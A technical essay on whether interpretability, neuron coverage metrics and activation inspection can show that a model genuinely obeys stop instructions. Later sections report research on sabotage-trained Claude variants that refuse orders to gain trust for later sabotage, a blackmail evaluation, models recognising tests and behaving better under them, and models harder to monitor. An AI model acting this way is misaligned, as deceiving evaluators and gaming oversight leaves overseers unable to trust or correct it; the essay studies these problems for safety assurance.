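Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, propose making interpretability a constraint on how developers build a network, instead of explaining it afterwards. They want modular networks with few connections and "audit hooks" that keep a permanent log of which circuits contributed to each decision. Buyers could then require circuit-level traceability in their contracts.

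The proposal does not include such a network, and its weak point is the labels on the circuits. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations may fit the same behaviour equally well, and that audits could turn into "explanation theater", in which a convincing story fails under scrutiny. A log recording that the "stop instruction" circuit was active is useful evidence only if someone has already shown that this circuit detects stop instructions.

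Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built the closest thing so far to a network that people could review. An ordinary, dense network uses almost all its weights. The team trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand was left.

They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an automatic procedure searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it while every other part of the model was frozen at its average activation. This test of sufficiency was not very demanding, because the target loss was 0.15, roughly what a model would score by giving the right answer a probability of 86% each time. Gao and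 colleagues could make the circuits more accurate by adding connections. They also tested whether each circuit was necessary by disabling only that circuit, which severely damaged performance. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons or similar small parts) and 9 connections. Near the start of the network, one component detects opening quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first component to find the opening mark and copies the second component's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The mechanism is easy to follow, and it is a design in the sense that a programmer might have written it.

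The circuit is also nearly dedicated to its task. It uses 9 of the 41 connections its four main components have, so a reviewer would have to explain only 32 more. Some of the nodes also respond to things outside this task. A second circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested, was less dedicated. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their simplified account have another 1,217.

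This second circuit is nevertheless the best evidence that reading a network can serve as a design review. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues found that it averages a bracket signal over all the text so far, rather than counting the open brackets, and writes two if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In a text of 10 word fragments, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model answers correctly. In a text of 40 fragments, two open brackets give only 0.05, and the model wrongly closes just one.

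Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long lists, then confirmed it in the complete model. They also fooled the model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. A reviewer who compared "average the brackets" with a requirement to count them would notice the error immediately, without thinking to test a long list.

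Gao and colleagues report that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. They found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. None of the 20 tasks is as complicated as recognising who has authority to give an instruction.

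*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the idea to single weights. Many of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. For dense networks, this result supports Cofer's view that tracing individual weights to requirements is pointless, but for sparse ones such tracing begins to look possible, although a single weight can still take part in many circuits.

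The zero weights may be even more useful to a reviewer than the remaining ones. If two neurons have no connection between them, the first cannot directly influence the second, whatever the input. Reviewers of dense networks lack this kind of evidence that something is absent. The evidence is only local, however, because the first neuron may still affect the second through other neurons.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. They suggest training a bridged model on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as refusal or deception, and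 using it in a safety case. R would be a natural candidate. But the reviewer would be reading the sparse model, and would miss anything the dense model did that the bridges failed to translate.

### The unexplained remainder

To rule out unintended behaviour, a reviewer has to know how much of the network is still unexplained. Anthropic had found 30 million features, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, researchers had found at most 3% of them.

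A better way to measure what an explanation leaves out is to replace part of the model with its explanation and see how much worse the model performs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated this for the best autoencoders of the time. With one inserted into a single layer, a language model usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. Studying whole circuits would require inserting autoencoders into several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

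Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report much better results from reading neurons directly. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When they switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions alone, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

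This impressive progress makes complete understanding look less remote than it did in 2024. But all these figures are averages over ordinary text, and unintended behaviour may be very rare. Suppose a hidden mechanism matters in only one prediction in a million, and removing it raises the loss on that prediction by 10. The average loss then rises by 0.00001. If the average loss is normally about 2, that is an increase of 0.0005%, which nobody would notice beside an increase of 2.9%. The maintenance-code routine in the earlier flight-control example could sit entirely within the part of the network that researchers had set aside as unimportant.

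In ordinary code, an unexplained block has a clear boundary, so a reviewer can find it and investigate. The unexplained part of a network may have no such boundary, because the descriptions are imperfect for a great many neurons at once. A small percentage can also amount to many cases. In a model with a million neurons, Cammarata's 2% comes to 40,000 cases if reviewers count positive and negative activations separately. Gross and colleagues had the same difficulty with their compact proofs.

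Researchers disagree widely about how much they already understand. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, puts it at less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor*. His estimate is hard to compare with Cammarata's figures because they probably measure different things. Researchers could describe what almost every neuron responds to and still not know how millions of them combine to produce a decision, which is what design assurance requires them to know.

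### Using a partial map

Many interpretability researchers would reply that a reviewer does not need to read everything. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons concern urgency, such as real incidents to investigate and models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Two leading teams therefore no longer make a full description of a network their priority, though Lindsey's reasons do not imply that one is impossible.

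A partial map can direct reviewers to the places that most need attention. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a model before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in the model. Engineers similarly review changes to an approved program and whatever those changes affect. A developer who trained a model to stop when told could examine the neurons that this training altered.

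The comparison with an approved program is imperfect because nobody has approved the network the developer started from. If that network had already learned from its training text to stop only under supervision, and later training left that mechanism unchanged, a review of the changes would not reveal it.

A partial map of a network is more decisive when it disproves a claim than when it supports one. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Finding the knowledge once refutes the claim that it is gone, even if most of the network remains unread. Failing to find it would have been much weaker evidence. Similarly, a reviewer could reject a model after finding one circuit that made stopping depend on supervision, but could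 not approve it just because the search had found no such circuit.

How much this matters depends on the assurance level. At level D, a partial map would give more insight into a network than DO-178C requires even for ordinary code. At level A, reviewers would need to account for the rest of the network.

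## Does covering the neurons in testing show that the behaviour has been tested?

Engineers use structural coverage to find code in an ordinary program that their tests never ran. Since 2017, researchers have tried to adapt this to neural networks by recording which neurons the tests activate. If this worked, a developer could find the untested parts of a network without first interpreting it. The evidence so far suggests that neuron coverage reflects how varied a set of tests is, but only weakly indicates whether the tests would find faults.

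### Counting active neurons

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* because code coverage is almost useless for networks. They ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malicious files. The inputs ran every line of the code but strongly activated at most a third of the neurons. In the three large image classifiers, the share was between 0.3% and 1.5%.

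They define the neuron coverage of a set of tests *T* as

NC(*T*) = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one test in *T*) / (all neurons)

where *t* is a threshold that the tester chooses.

Pei and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. One of its neurons responds to noses and another to the colour red. If the network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car, random tests will probably miss the error, because few pictures show red noses. This is a good argument for testing unusual combinations, but neuron coverage doesn't count combinations. An ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the red one, so these two pictures cover both neurons even if no red-nosed face is tested.

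### Full coverage of a network that fails half the time

The same weakness appears in a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs, *a* and *b*, each range from 0 to 10, and it should stop for every pair of values. Its two hidden neurons compute max(0, *a*) and max(0, *b*), and it stops if 10 − *a* − *b* is above 0.

The test (1, 1) activates both neurons. The result is 8, so the network stops and passes the test. Neuron coverage is now 100%, and a tester who relied on it would finish testing. At (9, 9) the same two neurons are active, but the result is −8 and the network does not stop. The network fails whenever *a* + *b* is 10 or more, which is half of the possible inputs.

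A programmer could make the same mistake in a single line that stops if *a* + *b* is less than 10 and otherwise carries on. The test (1, 1) passes, but the coverage report shows that the instruction to carry on never ran. Someone wrote that instruction, so a reviewer can ask which requirement it meets. It meets none, so the reviewer finds the fault without testing (9, 9).

The network has no unused part. Its fault lies in the constant 10 and the two weights of −1, which it uses for every input. Code coverage is informative because an unexecuted branch is a choice that somebody wrote down and a reviewer can question. A neuron is not such a choice, whether or not the tests activate it.

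Coverage of the ordinary code that reads the network's output and acts on it would show that the "carry on" branch had not run, but this helps only because this network should always stop. A useful model has to carry on most of the time, so its tests would run both branches, and coverage would not reveal that it also carries on at (9, 9).

An inactive neuron is not much more informative, because it might respond to something rare and dangerous or to nothing at all. Pei and colleagues found some neurons in the later layers of their image networks so hard to activate that they left those layers out when they timed how long it took to reach full coverage. Under DO-178C, a developer could not leave out a block of code just because the tests had trouble reaching it. Reliable descriptions of neurons, which Tigges and colleagues are trying to produce, would help. If a description linked an inactive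 neuron to the absence of supervision, the evaluator would know what to test next, but mostly from the description rather than from the coverage measurement.

### Finer ways to count

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed several stricter measures. They first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. For *k*-multisection coverage, they divide the range between these two values into *k* equal sections and count how many the tests reach:

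KMNC = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (*k* × number of neurons)

Boundary coverage concerns values outside the range:

NBC = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × number of neurons)

A variant called strong activation coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above their range. Top-*k* coverage is the share of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one test. Ma and colleagues also count the different combinations of most active neurons that the tests produce.

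The table applies these measures to the stopping example, assuming the training data covered the whole range from 0 to 10. It includes an older, very strict measure that requires a test for every possible pattern of neurons being on or off.

| Measure | Tests that reach 100% in the stopping example | Do they expose the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | (1, 1) | No |
| *k*-multisection, *k* = 10 | 19 tests | Not necessarily |
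| Top-1 | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | No |
| Boundary | None, because no permitted input leaves the training range | No |
| Every on/off pattern | (1, 1), because both neurons are always on | No |

For multisection coverage, a tester can keep *b* at 0.2 while *a* takes the values 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, and then keep *a* at 0.2 while *b* goes from 1.5 to 9.5. These 19 tests reach every section of both neurons, and the network passes them all because *a* + *b* never exceeds 9.7. Narrower sections would not help, since the tester could always keep one input close to zero.

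*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes measures that do consider neurons together. One of them, from a tool called TensorFuzz, puts a test in a new cluster if a layer's outputs are far enough from all those seen before, and then counts the clusters. With a minimum distance of 5, (9, 9) would be in a different cluster from (1, 1), so a tester looking for new clusters would have a reason to try inputs like (9, 9). This works well in the example because the hidden neurons copy the inputs, so spreading out the activations also spreads out the tests. A large network has thousands of neurons in a layer, and the activations for two inputs can be far apart in ways that don't affect whether the model stops.

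Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compare each test with the training data. They call an input surprising if the network's activations differ from those that the training data produced, and they think a good test should be surprising, but not too surprising. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two ways to measure this. One estimates how likely the network is to have met a similar input in training, and the other calculates the distance between the two sets of activations. To turn surprise into coverage, researchers set a lower and an upper limit and divide the interval between them into buckets:

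SC = (buckets that contain at least one test) / (all buckets)

If the network in the example had trained only on small values of *a* and *b*, (9, 9) would be surprising, and a tester who wanted to fill the buckets might well try it. But if its training data had included large values with the wrong answers, (9, 9) would not be surprising. Surprise coverage can therefore help find gaps in the training data, but is much less useful for finding bad behaviour the network learned from the data.

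### An imitation of MC/DC

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, came closest to copying what aviation does. They treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. In their "sign-sign" coverage, a pair made up of neuron *i* and neuron *j* in the next layer counts as covered if the tests include two inputs for which:

- *i* is on for one input and off for the other;
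- every other neuron in *i*'s layer stays on or stays off;
- *j* also switches on or off.

Coverage is the share of such pairs that the tests cover. Three variants replace one or both of the switches with a large change in value, and the tester decides what counts as large.

In the stopping example, neither hidden neuron ever switches off, so no permitted tests could achieve sign-sign coverage. The value-sign variant works better if testers treat the output as a neuron too. It then requires a pair of tests in which the hidden neurons change value but stay on, while the output changes sign. Any such pair includes an input for which the network fails to stop.

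The imitation is loose, however, because a neuron's activation can change a great deal while the neuron stays on. In Sun and colleagues' own example, the input (0.1, 0) gives the three neurons in one layer activations of 0.4, 0 and 0, and the input (0, −1) gives them activations of 0, 2 and 0. By the paper's definitions, only the first neuron has switched, because the second counts as on even at 0. The total of a neuron in the next layer falls from 0.8 to −14, so it switches off, and the pair counts as covered.

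But that total is twice the first activation, minus seven times the second, plus the third. Switching off the first neuron alone would lower the total only from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as on. The entire −14 comes from the second neuron, whose activation rose from 0 to 2, so the criterion attributes the change to the wrong neuron. MC/DC avoids this problem in software because a true-or-false condition that keeps its value has not changed at all.

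Sun and colleagues tried the criteria on ten small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Their tool reached between 86.7% and 100% sign-sign coverage, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs it generated were adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that the right answer stays the same but the network's answer changes. These results show that the criteria are practical for small networks and that the tests find errors. They don't show how much the criteria contributed, because the tool also looked for the smallest possible difference between the two inputs in each pair, which by itself makes adversarial examples more likely.

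### The case for coverage

Supporters can reply that nobody has to treat 100% coverage as proof of anything. Coverage can still be useful for generating tests automatically, which is what Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore to do. Their tool takes several networks trained for the same task and an input on which they all agree. It picks one network and alters the input step by step to increase

(the other networks' confidence in the original answer) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in it) + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet)

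The first two terms push the networks to disagree and the last one raises coverage, with the constants λ₁ and λ₂ setting the balance. The tool restricts the changes to realistic ones, such as darkening a picture or adding specks of dirt to the camera lens. When the networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so nobody has to label the picture.

The tool would be useful to a developer whatever the coverage figure means. It found thousands of errors, averaging about one a second on a laptop. One steering network correctly turned left on a bend, but turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. Pei and colleagues also added 100 of the generated images to the training data of digit-recognising networks, which improved accuracy by 1–3% more than adding the same number of random or adversarial images.

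To find out what coverage added, Pei and colleagues ran the tool with and without the last term, starting from 2,000 images of digits:

| Run | Average change to the image, without → with | Disagreements found, without → with | Neuron coverage, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 | 69.4% → 70.6% |
| 2 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 | 66.7% → 67.8% |
| 3 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 | 68.9% → 70.2% |

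With coverage included, the tool found 10–14% fewer disagreements but changed the images more. Pei and colleagues regard this as an improvement, because a tool can produce any number of disagreements by making tiny changes to one faulty image. A varied set of failures is indeed more useful to a developer than a long list of near-duplicates. However, they measured variety by the pixel-by-pixel difference between the generated images and the originals. An image can move further from its original and still expose the same fault, so the experiment doesn't show that coverage led to more kinds of fault.

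Another of their results is better evidence that coverage reflects variety. In a network of 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared about 74 of their roughly 84 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared only about 46. A test set with many digits will therefore cover more neurons than an equally large set with only one digit.

### Faults, or just more tests

Ma and colleagues went further and suggested that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects. They measured coverage on a standard set of test images, added adversarial examples, and measured it again. For one digit-recognising network, coverage with 10,000 sections per neuron rose from 39.7% to 52.3%, and boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%.

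The second test set had 20,000 images, twice as many as the first. Each image puts a neuron's output in only one of its 10,000 sections. If outputs fell into the sections uniformly at random, 10,000 images would reach about 63% of them and 20,000 about 86%, even if none of the new images exposed an error. The experiment needed a comparison with 10,000 correctly classified images added to the first set.

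The same arithmetic makes multisection coverage poor at ranking individual tests. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that almost every test, taken alone, gets the same score because it reaches one section of each neuron. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) also found that using coverage to decide which tests to run first was neither effective nor efficient, though that paper was promoting a rival method.

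Other researchers had raised doubts by then. Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that structural coverage of networks could be misleading. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues asked whether neuron coverage was meaningful, and Yan and colleagues examined whether it correlated with model quality. Yang and colleagues revisited that question in a 2022 replication. Summarising the results of this period in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) report that higher coverage does not always go with a better model, and that coverage is often less effective than methods that look for adversarial examples directly. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage could be counterproductive, because it could produce less natural inputs and be associated with finding fewer faults. This is plausible, since the easiest way to activate a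 neuron that rarely activates may be to give the network an unrealistic image.

### A measure that falls when testers add tests

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, or NLC, to overcome some of these problems. NLC has no threshold or sections. It measures how much the neurons' outputs vary across the tests, and how much they vary together. For a layer of *m* neurons,

NLC = (1/*m*²) × Σ |cov(*i*, *j*)|

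where cov(*i*, *j*) is the covariance of the outputs of neurons *i* and *j*, and the sum runs over all pairs, including each neuron paired with itself. The values for all the layers are then added together. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, NLC did better than the earlier measures.

Kim and colleagues argue that NLC is not really a coverage measure, and they illustrate this with one neuron. Suppose two tests give it activations of +10 and −10, so the mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. If a tester adds two tests with activations of +5 and −5, the variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, although the suite now tests more than before. Engineers cannot use coverage to track progress if it can fall when they add tests.

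Yuan and colleagues had noticed this and proposed ignoring any test that would lower the value. But then the result depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with +5 and −5 come first, they raise the value from 0 to 25, and the other two raise it to 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, the value reaches 100 and the other two are ignored because they would lower it. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times to see whether the order matters in practice. On small images the lowest value was up to 4.22% below the highest, and on a larger and more varied collection the gap reached 10.42%. The last layer also contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, so the total reflected little of the rest of the network.

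NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot know when testing is sufficient. The older measures avoid these problems because they count separate items, such as neurons or sections, and an item stays covered when more tests are added. They are therefore proper coverage measures, whether or not covering those items is useful.

Kim and colleagues also object to how Yuan and colleagues evaluated NLC. Yuan and colleagues slightly altered some test images without changing the network's answers. They assumed that a good measure should score the altered set below the original because the altered images exposed no errors. Kim and colleagues tested this assumption by making 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network. The original images exposed 44 of them and the altered images exposed 46, a small difference but enough to refute the assumption. A test that the current network passes can still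 be valuable because it may catch a fault in a later version.

### Coverage in language models

Most of this work concerned image networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on transformer-based language models, the largest of which was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama. One of the researchers, Lei Ma, had led the work on DeepGauge, and this study includes the comparison that DeepGauge lacked.

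Ren and colleagues took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. One had small changes, such as "Htow" for "How", that left the model's answer unchanged. The other had similar changes, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", that made the answer wrong. The researchers then added either the harmless versions or the error-causing ones to the original texts and measured how much coverage rose.

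Harmless changes and changes that caused errors both usually raised coverage, and by nearly the same amount. For models of Llama's type, boundary coverage rose by an average of 21.6 percentage points with the harmless changes and 22.1 with the ones that caused errors. Across all the measures and models, the changes that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones, according to the paper's main finding, or 0.28% in its detailed results. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so they were probably real, but they are far too small to be useful. A tester who saw coverage rise would learn that the new texts differed from the old ones, but almost nothing about whether the model had got them wrong.

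The measures were better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with sets made by lightly altering a small number of texts many times. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations of measure, setting and model. In 30 of 33, it also correctly ranked sets by how well they represented different categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Most of the exceptions involved NLC or low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.25, BERT, an older language model, reached 100% neuron coverage on the original texts, so no other set could score higher.

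These results are encouraging, but for the first ranking Yuan and colleagues treated noisy copies of a few inputs as obviously less varied than a full test set, an assumption that Kim and colleagues had criticised. Kim and colleagues found that copies of 100 randomly chosen images produced nearly the same distribution of activations as the full set, while copies of 100 similar images did not. Whether one set is more varied than another therefore depends partly on how the researcher chooses the examples and measures variety. The ranking by category is more convincing, because one of its comparisons is between equally large sets that contain one category or two.

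Like Pei and colleagues, Ren and colleagues used coverage to generate tests. They made 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 originals and kept a text to alter further if it raised coverage.

| Method | Texts that caused errors, out of 10,000 | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 | None |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
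| Guided by strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The combined method raised the share of texts that caused errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, an increase of nearly 29%. That is a worthwhile gain for a developer who wants to find errors. Neuron coverage alone, the original measure, added just 0.15 percentage points. Every method was given the same number of texts but not the same amount of time, and random changes might have found more errors with another four minutes. For models that write text rather than classify it, the combined method took more than two extra hours.

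### Covering the requirement to stop

The danger for R is again a model that stops only when there are signs of supervision. Suppose one neuron detects those signs, and every trial contains them. The neuron is then active in every trial, so it counts as covered. The model fails when this neuron is off, but neuron coverage does not require a trial in which it is off.

Sun and colleagues' criteria are better in this respect, because they require neurons to switch. An evaluator who noticed that a neuron had been on in every trial would have a good reason to look for a trial that turned it off, and might discover a condition nobody had thought of. But Ren and colleagues left sign-sign coverage out of their study because of the computation it requires, which grows with the square of both the number of tests and the number of neurons, so doubling both would multiply the work by 16. A language model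 also has many neurons that stay on or off throughout a set of trials for harmless reasons, such as responding to the language of the conversation.

Coverage measures for text can also miss neurons that activate only briefly. Ren and colleagues average each neuron's activation over all the word fragments in the input, so a neuron with an activation of 10 on one fragment of a 1,000-fragment conversation and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.01. A neuron that responds only to the word "stop" could therefore seem inactive in a long conversation, even if it determined what the model did next. Recording the highest activation instead would avoid this, but would make coverage easier to achieve, because a long text gives each neuron many chances to become active.

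Researchers have also begun to apply coverage to harmful prompts, which try to get a language model to do something its developer has forbidden. If such prompts produce unusual activations, a tester could use coverage to find new ones, or a monitor could use it to detect them. Ren and colleagues leave one type to future work, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. They point out that their results may not carry over to these attacks, which deliberately change the meaning of the input, unlike the misspellings they studied. Even if coverage detected harmful prompts well, that would be evidence only about unusual inputs, and an ordinary instruction to stop, given when nobody seems to be watching, might not produce unusual activations.

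Coverage could still help evaluators choose their trials. Suppose a developer can generate 100,000 conversations that contain an instruction to stop, but has only enough people to judge 5,000 of the results. Choosing 5,000 that cover many neurons would probably give a more varied set than choosing the first 5,000. Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage in a similar way to select texts to label. The developer could reasonably report coverage as a way of selecting trials, but it would be misleading to present the coverage figure as the share of the model's stopping behaviour that the trials had examined.

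### What would make a criterion acceptable

Kim and colleagues note that even for ordinary software, no theory guarantees that a stricter coverage criterion finds more faults, and experiments have not settled the question. Regulators can accept code coverage anyway because it also helps reviewers find code that no requirement calls for. Neuron coverage cannot be used this way as long as nobody can say what most neurons are for, so it is worth using only if it predicts which sets of tests will find faults.

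A convincing study would start with networks that have known faults. Kim and colleagues recommend real faults that developers have met in practice, or artificial ones until someone assembles a good collection of real ones. Researchers would then build many sets of tests for each network, and record the size, variety and coverage of each set, along with the number of faults it exposed. In the simplest analysis, they would fit

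faults exposed = β₀ + β₁ × size + β₂ × variety + β₃ × coverage

and check whether β₃ was clearly above zero. If it was not, coverage would add nothing to what a tester could learn by counting the tests and checking how varied they were, which is usually much cheaper. The researchers would have to measure variety from the inputs themselves, for example by topic and wording. If they measured it from the activations, they would be controlling for much of what coverage measures, and could dismiss a useful criterion by mistake.

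For R, the faulty networks could be language models that researchers had trained to stop only under some condition, such as signs of supervision, a particular wording or a nearly finished task. Each test set might contain 500 stop instructions, with a similar mix of tasks and phrasings. If the sets with higher coverage exposed more of the faulty models, including those with conditions not used to design the criterion, an evaluator would have a good reason to use it. The criterion would also need three properties that NLC lacks: adding a test should never lower the result, the order of the tests should not affect it, and developers should be able to agree in advance on how much coverage is enough.

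## Can inspecting a model's internals show why it defers?

Coverage figures summarise many trials. An auditor can also study the activations in a single trial to try to determine why the model stopped. The main question for R is whether this can distinguish a model that accepts correction from one that stops only when it expects a test, since both can have the same perfect record. If it can, reviewers will be able to check why a model defers, as they did for the red traffic light by reading two lines of code.

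Sometimes a model writes down its reasons, so auditors don't have to inspect its internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic. In one trial, an employee without the necessary authority ordered such a model to release another AI model. The saboteur's written reasoning mentioned its hidden goal, then considered that the order might be a test and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It refused. Auditors who saw only its actions would have counted this as good behaviour. But nobody had trained this model to hide its reasons, and auditors need other evidence when a model does hide them.

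### What would count as evidence

A model may recognise a test and still stop for some other reason, just as a conscientious employee may notice an inspector and carry on as before. Auditors therefore need more than an internal sign of recognition. They need to know whether the model's stopping depends on it. The most direct way to find out is to change whether the model recognises the test, keep the instruction to stop the same, and see whether it still stops.

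Researchers can do this with a steering vector. They run the model on a prompt which states that it is undergoing a test, and on a matching prompt that does not, and subtract one set of activations from the other:

*v* = *h*(test) − *h*(control)

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model works strengthens the test signal, and subtracting it weakens the signal. If an authorised person gives the same instruction to stop each time, the two models should behave differently:

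| Setting | Test signal | Model that accepts correction | Model that complies only when it expects a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Unchanged | Stops | Stops |
| Test | Suppressed | Stops | Carries on |
| Real use | Unchanged | Stops | Carries on |
| Real use | Strengthened | Stops | Stops |

The first two rows work like a pair of MC/DC tests, because only one condition changes between them. The comparison is looser than in code because a steering vector changes thousands of numbers at once, and may also affect how suspicious the model is or how well it follows instructions. If the model carries on after suppression, the researchers should try random vectors of the same size and check that the model still does ordinary tasks. If the model still stops, the vector may have missed part of the test signal, or the network may have a second way of detecting tests. Like a partial map of a network,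 the experiment therefore gives stronger evidence against a model than for it.

### Internal signs that a model recognises a test

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to turn a model's activations into sentences by training two copies of the model together. The first copy receives the activations at one point in a text and writes a short description. The second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Both copies are trained to bring the rebuilt activations closer to the originals, so a description that helps the second copy should contain information that was in the activations.

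Researchers generated descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations during a well-known test. In the test, the model learns that the engineer about to replace it is having an affair, and evaluators check whether it blackmails the engineer. In one run it did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

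To measure how common this was, they took 50 random points from each conversation and counted the conversation as test-aware if the description of any point mentioned a test. More than 5% of conversations were test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The same measure flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations inside Anthropic, both about designing evaluations.

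Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so the researchers checked the measure indirectly. Steering Opus 4.6 towards test recognition raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from it lowered the measure. More realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged. This is good evidence that the descriptions reflect something real. But the percentages are only useful for comparison, and on the blackmail test the measure showed less awareness than the model's own writing did. The descriptions also often contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements.

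System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now include evidence of this kind. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this had so far affected behaviour only modestly. The earlier card for Opus 4.6 described an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signal that it was being tested. According to *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, a critical commentary on that card, misaligned behaviour increased, most of all cooperation with human misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever set the model up.

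The suppression result suggests that some of Opus 4.6's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that it was being tested. It is little evidence about R, though, because a model that becomes more willing to follow harmful instructions might also become more willing to follow an instruction to stop. Testing R would require repeating the experiment with stop instructions, and with interruptions at points where stopping would prevent the model from finishing its task.

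Anthropic's more recent models may be harder to study this way. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, ranks it among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. For R, an auditor would therefore have to distinguish a third possibility from the first two, that the model stops for anyone who sounds authorised.

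*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review, argues that the card underestimates how much the model recognizes that it is being tested, and that many of the evaluators belong to the same model family as the model they evaluate. Agreement between them may therefore reflect shared assumptions. The review concludes that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe.

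### Why a deception probe may not measure deception

A probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, requires fewer resources. Researchers collect activations *h* from honest and deceptive answers, then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *c* so that the score *w*·*h* + *c* is high for the deceptive ones. Even if the score also separates new examples, the probe may not be measuring deception.

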